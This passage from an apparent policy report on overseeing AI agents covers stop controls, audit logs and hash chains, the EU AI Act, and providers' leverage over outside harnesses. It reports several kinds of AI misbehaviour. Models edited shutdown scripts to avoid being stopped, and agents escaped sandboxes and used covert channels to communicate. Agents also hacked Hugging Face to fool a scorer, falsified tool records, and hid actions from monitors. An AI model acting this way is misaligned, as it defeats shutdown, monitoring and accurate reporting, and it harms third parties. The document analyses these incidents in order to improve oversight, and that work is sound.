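Yue needed her agent to stop immediately, but stopping other jobs abruptly can leave them in a worse state than letting them run for another minute. Suppose the office assistant opens a gap in the company's firewall to transfer files and plans to close it afterwards. If someone kills the process during the transfer, the gap stays open.

Locks cause a similar problem. A program may lock a record to keep others from changing it at the same time. If the program stops without releasing the lock, staff may be unable to open a client's account. An abrupt stop can also leave it unclear what the agent has done. If the assistant sends an invoice but stops before recording that it did, the next run may send the invoice again. Agents restored to an earlier point made this kind of mistake in the rollback experiment described above.

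A safe stopping state is one in which no action is half done, nobody is waiting on a lock and a person can see what remains. Suppose the assistant is sending 200 invoices when its owner presses stop. The harness could respond as follows:

1. Refuse all new tool calls, stop starting subagents and suspend the schedule.
2. Finish or reverse whatever is in progress. Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Nobody can reverse a sent email, so the harness asks the mail server whether it accepted the last one.
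3. Release any locks and undo temporary changes, such as the gap in the firewall.
4. Report the result: the assistant sent 119 invoices, one is uncertain and 80 remain.

When an agent is stopped, the harness should undo its temporary changes without relying on the model. If the model has been following instructions in a malicious email, giving it another turn to clean up also gives it another chance to act on them. The harness therefore needs to record how to undo each temporary change before the agent makes it.

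An orderly stop also needs a deadline, perhaps 60 seconds, after which the harness ends any processes still running. An orderly stop is suitable when a user has changed their mind or an agent has overspent. If the agent is deleting records or sending out private data, the company should cut it off immediately and repair the unfinished work later.

### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

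The requirement covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It would probably cover an office assistant that ranks job applicants but not one that drafts replies. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

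Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and does not define a safe state. It requires only what is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. That flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both medical devices and recruitment software, but it leaves open whether a button that ends the main loop but leaves a background subagent running would be enough. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider would have a stronger case for compliance if it had tested the stop on a job with subagents, queued actions and a schedule.

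### Whether a model may interfere with a stop

A stop can also fail because the agent interferes with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sometimes altered the shutdown script and carried on, and several did so even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

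Critics, including researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, since they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment and made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade then ran many more trials with more models. Clearer instructions generally reduced interference with the shutdown, but some models still interfered, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and where the instruction appeared.

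A model may treat a shutdown script like any other obstacle to finishing its task, so these experiments do not establish that the models wanted to preserve themselves. When designing a stop control, the motive matters less than the models' ability to edit the script. The control should run on a separate system, under an account the agent cannot use.

The monitor that triggers an automatic stop needs the same protection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which might have prevented an automatic stop. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified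 the fixes.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

After the DNS incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. The stop was fleet-wide because it applied according to a model's capability and access to tools, regardless of whether a particular agent had misbehaved. This breadth was justified because if one model could find a way out of its environment, others running on the same infrastructure might find it too.

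OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in its own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also communicated by manipulating data in a processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, and timing how long it took to load. Channels like that make it risky to stop one agent and assume that the others are unaffected.

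OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. By then, it had fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This claim is fairly modest because it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

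OpenAI did not restore live internet access, and its frontier models now train in an "offline world" of stored web pages. According to Engadget, this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would have to achieve. The company also decided for itself when to restart training, and published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, three weeks after the restart.

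OpenAI had restarted more gradually after an earlier pause. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said then that its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Help Net Security reported that many other workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and that OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work. Putting that work first is sensible because a company needs some of it to decide whether the rest can safely resume.

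Both pauses mainly affected OpenAI's own research, where the company controls the machines and can tolerate lost work. Stopping customers' agents would be harder. Some would be halfway through jobs for businesses that had no warning, and harnesses on customers' computers could keep running commands they had already started. A provider would need to decide in advance who can order a stop and how customers will find out what their agents left unfinished. It should also practise the stop on test accounts with jobs in progress.

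## Activity logs and outside audit

After stopping an agent, a company has to work out what the agent did, who told it to, and which rule allowed it. The main evidence is the audit log, a record of the agent's actions kept so that someone else can check them later. Investigators can use the log to answer questions they think of afterwards, whereas a live monitor detects only what someone set it up to detect.

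*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity in detail, which in some ways makes them easier to track than human assistants. In practice, visibility is still limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring.

### What a useful record contains

Jin and colleagues list "repudiation" among the threats to an agent system, meaning that the company running the agent can't determine which tool call or decision caused a failure. A useful log records both the model's request and the decision to allow or deny it, because either could have caused the failure.

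Suppose a finance clerk asks the office assistant why Harlow, the client from the memory example, hasn't paid. The assistant starts a subagent to check the billing details, and the subagent changes a stored note. The harness could write this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 412, at 14:06:09 |
| Agent | Subagent B |
| Parent agent | Office assistant, run A |
| Model version | Model 4.2 |
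| Scaffolding version | Harness 2.8, with tool list 31 |
| User | Finance clerk, account 118 |
| Instruction | From the user: "Find out why Harlow hasn't paid." From the parent: "Check Harlow's billing address and correct it if it has changed." |
| Tool call | Update client note 88 |
| Permission decision | Allowed by rule 12, under which client notes need no approval |
| Result | Saved |
| Memory change | New address replaces old one; source is email 5521 |

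If the new address is false, an investigator can go straight to email 5521. The record also shows that the parent agent, not the clerk, asked for the note to be changed, and that rule 12 allowed it. If the record left out the parent agent and its instruction, the clerk would appear to be responsible for the change.

An investigator needs to know which version of the scaffolding was running, because in Chen's compaction tests, changing the summariser alone could make an agent break far more rules. This version is easy to leave out of a log because few users know it. The tool list needs its own version number, since outside makers can change their tools at any time.

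The log should also include refused calls, because a blocked attempt can explain later steps that look harmless on their own, as with OpenAI's long-running model. When the harness compacts a run, the log should keep both the full history, which records what happened, and the summary, which records the context the model had when it acted.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An ordinary log is a file, and whoever controls the computer can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and almost any change to the text gives a different code. In the chain, each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

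codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. A toy rule that shows the principle multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the log records that an agent read 12 emails, deleted 40 and sent 3.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
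| Deleted 40 | 12 × 7 + 40 = 124 | 24 |
| Sent 3 | 24 × 7 + 3 = 171 | 71 |

Suppose someone then changes "Deleted 40" to "Deleted 4". An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 88 for that entry, but the stored code is 24, so the entry has changed since the harness wrote it.

A more careful forger would also replace the second code with 88 and the third with 19, so that the whole log checks out. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two entries remain correct and don't show that a third existed. Comparing the log with an outside copy of the latest code, 71, reveals both changes, because neither false log ends in 71.

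(The toy rule would be useless in practice, since "Deleted 140" gives the same code as "Deleted 40". With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a code.)

The more often the company sends out the latest code, the fewer entries someone could remove unnoticed. Hourly copies leave up to an hour's entries exposed, while a copy every minute leaves at most 40 exposed for an agent that takes 40 actions a minute. The code is short and does not disclose the entries, so an outside party can hold it without seeing anybody's mail. However, the harness should mix a random value into each entry before computing the code. Otherwise, someone could confirm a guess about a short entry by computing the code for that guess.

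A hash chain shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the harness wrote it. If an agent can falsify the result of a tool call before it reaches the log, the chain will preserve the false result. A separate process that the agent can't reach should therefore write the log.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal for making agents visible to outsiders, and it predates most current products. It examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It focuses on agents in use because testing before release can't account for the tools and scaffolding that people add later.

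An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's outputs. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. It might show only that an agent is involved, or it might show which one. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier (it matters more on a purchase than on a draft) and who can see it.

Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents, and list the people and companies responsible. It could also describe the specific agent's tools, memory, planning and permissions, so the proposal covers scaffolding directly. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

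Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their Index don't even disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI.

Real-time monitoring doesn't have to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes a harmful text message without keeping the chat. It works best for clear violations, such as a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a usage cap. A monitor that covers many agents can also detect patterns that don't show up in any one agent's activity, such as prices that keep moving together, which may mean the agents are colluding.

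Logs are useful for investigating harm that takes longer to appear. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, hires people and then assesses their performance. Bias might show up only when someone looks at many hires over a long period. The log may therefore have to be kept after the agent stops running, and investigators may need to combine the logs of two agents if the second took over the first one's memory.

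The deployer can log how a tool affected the agent, and the tool's provider can log what the agent did with the tool. If both keep logs, an agent that falsifies one will usually leave a mismatch with the other.

Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption and want more research on the harms. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes further, urging governments to support identifiers and to work with developers on understanding how agents behave. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying test tasks instead of real users' activity. That's reasonable for routine research, but test tasks won't explain what went wrong in a real incident.

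### Who should hold the log

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can compare failures across many customers | May be investigating itself; collects many customers' private data in one place |
| Deployer | Knows the task and can act quickly | May be at fault; may lack the expertise to read the log |
| Independent party | Has no product to defend | Needs funding, strong security and somebody's permission to look |
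| Regulator | Can compel disclosure and compare companies | Could use the records for surveillance; may lack the staff to read them |

For the office assistant, the deployer could keep the full log, an independent party could keep only the latest codes, and a regulator could demand particular records after a serious incident. This would prevent the deployer from secretly rewriting the log, without giving any outsider years of its correspondence.

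Privacy is the strongest argument against central custody of logs. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of a person's work, information about the agent amounts to information about the person. Deployers already see the inputs and outputs of the agents they host, so a government could watch people through agents more easily than it could watch them directly.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how detailed the records are and how many of them anyone can see. Detail ranges from summary statistics through records without names to fully identifiable ones. Access can cover all records, only the results of approved searches, or specific records that someone requests for a compelling reason. An investigator tracing Harlow's false address needs identifiable records from a few runs, while a researcher studying how often subagents change stored notes needs only totals.

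Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy, but it can erase the evidence of where an error began. Chan and colleagues mention a "no-logging" arrangement at Google that kept logs for 72 hours. In the earlier memory example, Harlow complained on Friday about an error that began with Monday's email, and under a 72-hour limit the record of that email would already be gone.

### The Hugging Face records

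The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of how much outsiders can learn from agent records. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of two models with their usual safeguards off, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages in a shared service for installing software. Some reached the internet through that service, and between July 11 and 13 agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

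OpenAI published its report on August 26, the same day as a joint report from METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the joint report is 91.

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

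- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On July 5, after the software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking evaluations two days later.
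- On July 19, six days after the breach ended, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The records existed, but nobody with the authority to stop the work had put them together, so better logging alone would probably not have prevented the breach.

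### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI (2026) said in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. It had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its understanding of what the models had done.

For METR's joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

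The outside reviewers first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The final set held about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board.

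The extra records changed the findings. For example, the investigators thought until the third visit that a term in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had been coordinating much of the work. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they would have unknowingly published a less accurate account.

They also tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they held a bit over 90% of what those agents did there. The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

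### Where the two reports differ

| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the evidence from July 7 onward |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Falsified tool records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | False results in at least 96 transcripts |
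| OpenAI's safeguards and fixes | Describes them at length | Outside the agreed scope |

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

How to prevent this behavior depends on why the agents did it. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were looking for answers, but METR reports that many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to make the scorer accept a false success. In OpenAI's data, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Removing impossible tasks would therefore probably do more than guarding the answers.

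METR and Redwood's findings on falsified records conflict with OpenAI's statement. They found that in roughly 7% of their transcripts, agents had made a tool call appear to do one thing while the computer did another. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI may be referring to different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR describes the transcripts it received as the real record, distinct from the copies inside the agents' own containers, which some agents also tried to edit.

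The investigators couldn't resolve this because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Log designers should therefore record each command both where the harness issues it and where the computer runs it, and compare the two records.

Several other things remained beyond their reach:

- They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away.
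- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. A copy made outside that system as the messages arrived would have settled the question.
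- The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response.

### Independence on the company's terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. Paraphrases replaced some of the other quotations. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because it lets readers know about a restriction without revealing the withheld information.

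METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They still stand by their conclusions.

Greenblatt, Redwood's member of the team, calls the exercise an excellent precedent in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" (the NTSB is the US agency that investigates air crashes) and suggested that the law should require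 them after sufficiently serious incidents.

The critic has the better case on scope, because a company shouldn't choose which of its own decisions an investigation covers. The excluded subjects included the missed warnings and the failed safeguards, which an air-crash investigator would want to examine first. OpenAI was still more open than it had to be, and the report is far more informative than a press release.

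### The limits of reasoning records

The raw reasoning was valuable because tool calls seldom reveal a motive. In this incident, the agents often wrote explicitly that they wanted to trick the scorer. They seemed to assume that the scorer would read only their actions, which may be why they didn't disguise their reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. A model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning might reveal less in it, so investigators should treat reasoning as a lead and rely on tool calls and permission decisions to establish what happened.

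Activity logs can also be too long for people to read in full. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These reviewers produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the team didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. When one agent submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

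Greenblatt reports that a search for attempts to deceive people, rather than the scorer, rarely found any. That is reassuring, but the investigators relied on the same model for their analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It would have been better to use a reviewer model from another developer and have people check a random sample of its work.

Using OpenAI's models costs about $300 per transcript, excluding labor. Few companies would spend that on every run, and most wouldn't need to. They could store every transcript, review a sample automatically and closely read only those from runs that caused harm.

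### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

The EU AI Act has the clearest logging duties, and they cover scaffolding because they apply to a high-risk AI system as a whole. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

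None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The three articles leave gaps. They don't require a hash chain or any other way to detect tampering. Six months may be too short for the hiring agent in Chan and colleagues' example, though keeping personal data longer raises privacy problems. And if an agent calls a tool on someone else's server, the provider and deployer may have no control over that server's log.

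| Measure | Force | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems, including their scaffolding |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A bill | AI auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The companies that signed |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI |

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. This could make audits more trustworthy, but it wouldn't require anyone to log what an agent does.

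Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments about how a company runs itself have no legal force. An auditor might choose not to examine a harness and its permission records.

Embedded evaluators could examine the scaffolding more closely because they would work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. How much this achieves will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests some minimum terms. Evaluators should choose the period they examine and select the transcripts themselves. They should also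 see harness versions, permission decisions and security alerts, and be free to publish their conclusions with redactions only for security or genuine trade secrets. With that access, an evaluator at OpenAI could have read the June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach, and questioned the decision to let the evaluation continue.

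## Who can set conditions on scaffolding built by others

Embedded evaluators can examine scaffolding only at the companies that let them in. Much of the scaffolding in use comes from other developers, sometimes a single programmer with no safety staff. A basic agent loop is short, easy to copy and works with many models, so its author cannot recall it after publishing it. Anyone who wants to set conditions on it has to control something the agent needs, such as a model or an account, or pass a law that binds the people who sell or use it.

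### Why nobody can recall a published scaffold

An agent needs very little code. According to its PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, the minimal harness that Liu and Han tested, has an agent of about 100 lines of Python, plus a bit more for the connections around it. It works with models from any provider.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the results of running dozens of models in the mini-SWE-agent harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the 500 software problems. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came close, with GLM 5.3 solving 95.4% and Kimi K3 93.4%. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores are too near the maximum, so the list is of little use for judging which model is best. It does show that a strong model can do routine repairs without an elaborate harness. Epoch AI's *DeepSWE* describes a harder benchmark, with 113 tasks that its makers wrote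 from scratch. Every current entry on that benchmark also runs in mini-SWE-agent.

Models score higher on some tests in their makers' harnesses than in minimal ones. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which asks questions about large bodies of code, GPT-5.4 scores 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Small models may gain more. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.1% in Codex and 37.4% in a bare command-line scaffold. But on Vals AI's list, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both did worse in their makers' harnesses than in a minimal one. If Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their harnesses from everyone, some agents would lose a few points and a few would lose more, but people could still build capable agents.

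OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue struggled to stop, shows how fast a scaffold can spread. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as a side project. By March 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), it had 47,700 forks, which are copies that other people control. By April an estimated 135,000 or more instances were running. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and Tencent built a business platform on it. If its maintainers correct a dangerous default, each fork's owner decides whether to adopt the correction.

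Keeping scaffolding private does not guarantee control either. In March 2026 the code for Claude Code leaked by accident. Gundlach and colleagues argue that protecting scaffolds may matter as much as protecting models, though it gets much less attention. A leak could do more harm if the scaffold works well with many models, since it could improve all of them, while a thief would need access to Claude to benefit from a scaffold that works well only with Claude. A developer can make a stolen copy less useful by having the scaffold rely on services that only legitimate users can reach.

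Claude Code did not consistently lead in Liu and Han's tests, so the leak probably helped competitors only modestly. Seven of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index already publish their harnesses, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, ByteDance's Agent TARS and Browser Use.

### Where a condition can attach

Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply to most of the market. Other parties control other things agents need.

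| Lever | Who holds it | What it can do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of access | Model provider | Forbid a use or require a safeguard, and close accounts | Switch models, or disguise the harness |
| Identity checks | Model or tool provider | Keep risky functions for known customers | Borrow or steal an account |
| Rate limits | Model or tool provider | Slow an agent down | Spread the work over several accounts |
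| Tool directory | Directory's operator | Refuse to list an unsafe connector | Connect directly to the tool's address |
| App store | Store's operator | Review an app before people install it | Download the program from elsewhere |
| Services the agent contacts | Website or account provider | Refuse an action or ask for confirmation | Make the agent look like a person |

An outside harness sends its tool descriptions to the model provider with each request, so the provider can tell that an agent has a payment tool, for example. But the provider cannot see what the harness does with the model's reply. If the model requests a payment, the harness may ask the user first or make the payment without asking. A provider whose terms require user approval will therefore find it hard to check compliance without testing the product.

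Identity checks establish who the customer is, but an honest customer can still run a carelessly built harness. Rate limits reduce the scale of an accident but don't prevent it, since an agent might delete the wrong folder on its first request.

Directories and app stores mainly affect people who install agents through them. A phone user may have few other ways to install an agent, but anyone can download OpenClaw to a computer. A store's review also cannot cover a connector that the user adds later, so the harness should compare tool lists itself.

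The online services that agents connect to can set conditions on access whatever model or harness an agent uses, but they have difficulty recognising agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied publish a stable name and the network addresses they use, so that a website can verify them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome-like browser on a home or local connection. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots. ChatGPT Agent does the most to identify itself, attaching to every web request a digital signature that the website can check against a key OpenAI publishes.

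Perplexity argues that its assistant need not obey the files websites use to tell automated visitors to stay out, because it fetches pages much as a human assistant would. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

A signature proves that a request came from a particular agent, but an unsigned request may also come from an agent. So it is safer for a service to set conditions on the action than on who requests it. A bank that asks every customer to confirm a large transfer on a phone does not need to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form.

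### Anthropic's limits on outside harnesses

Anthropic used its access terms against outside harnesses several times in 2026. The dispute arose from Claude's two payment options. Subscribers log in and pay a flat monthly price, while developers use an API key and pay for each token. OpenCode and similar tools let people run agents at the flat price by sending Anthropic's servers a label that identified the tools as Claude Code.

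In January, Anthropic tightened its checks for disguised third-party harnesses, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that unofficial harnesses cause bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic cannot diagnose. The checks also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began restoring them. OpenCode quickly launched a $200 plan that reportedly used an enterprise connection, and its creator announced that people could use their OpenAI subscriptions in OpenCode.

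On April 4, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, cited capacity and said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web estimates that one OpenClaw agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. Even at the lower figure, 30 such days would cost $30,000, or 150 times the price of a $200 subscription. People could still use OpenClaw with Claude by buying extra usage or supplying an API key.

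In May Anthropic changed the rules again, announcing that it would allow outside tools on paid plans with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributes the change to the cost of automated use. Anthropic paused the change on June 15, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. Yet its *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending customers' requests through their plans, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. It is not obvious how the two pages together apply to an app like OpenClaw.

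Anthropic gave cost, capacity and technical support as its reasons. None of these measures required a harness to ask before deleting files, keep a log or have a working stop control. A user who paid API prices could still run OpenClaw with the same permissions, and Yue's agent would still have ignored her messages. Higher prices may have improved safety somewhat by reducing the number of agents running overnight, but only as a side effect.

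Critics suspected a further commercial motive. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and he accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. The timing fits this, but the cost of serving agents at a flat rate would be reason enough for the change.

Some earlier cutoffs were openly about competition. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. VentureBeat reports that xAI staff lost access to Claude in the coding tool Cursor under those terms in January. OpenAI had lost its access in August 2025. In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf got less than a week's notice before it lost most of its direct supply of Claude models.

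### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor mixed commercial and safety reasons more closely. Cursor, a harness with its own editor, offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new ones before then.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, which partly explains the timing of the decision.

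OpenAI said in the notice that it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to make sure integrations are safe at scale. It also said that more capable models give it a greater responsibility to see that customers use Astra within its terms. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a model at the Critical level for hacking from a company OpenAI did not trust, but a weaker one for withdrawing the older models. OpenAI did not name any unsafe feature in Cursor's harness.

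*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, points out that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. The same models would have run in the same harness, with a different party paying. IDC regards the withdrawal as OpenAI using model access to compete with Cursor, since OpenAI sells a rival product, Codex.

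OpenAI then changed its mind, extending Cursor's access on November 12 and announcing a new agreement on December 2. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the tool, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and OpenAI says it has improved its own safeguards.

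Neither company has published those protections. They might cover tools, logs and approvals, or they might mainly stop SpaceX from training its own models on OpenAI's outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guesses about a commercial motive, such as OpenAI wanting more revenue before it goes public, but adds that nothing confirms them.

The agreement at least shows that a provider can get new terms from a large harness builder by threatening to stop supplying it. The threat also affects people who did nothing wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

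A safety condition would be easier to tell from a commercial one if the provider published it and applied it to its own harness too. OpenAI could require every harness for a model like Astra to report serious incidents and to block irreversible actions until they are approved, with the block enforced outside the model. It could also require a separate key for each product, so that it can cut off one without the others. If these terms were public, outsiders could check whether OpenAI's own harness, Codex, met the same ones as Grok Build.

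### When the weights are open

These terms matter little to somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because no provider can see their requests or revoke their access. The model's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer is unlikely to notice a breach. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

A small company could afford the equipment for this. imec, a Belgian research institute, tested Qwen3.8-27B on coding tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) and reports that the model fits on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. In the minimal harness, the same model solved 86.0% of the problems on Vals AI's list.

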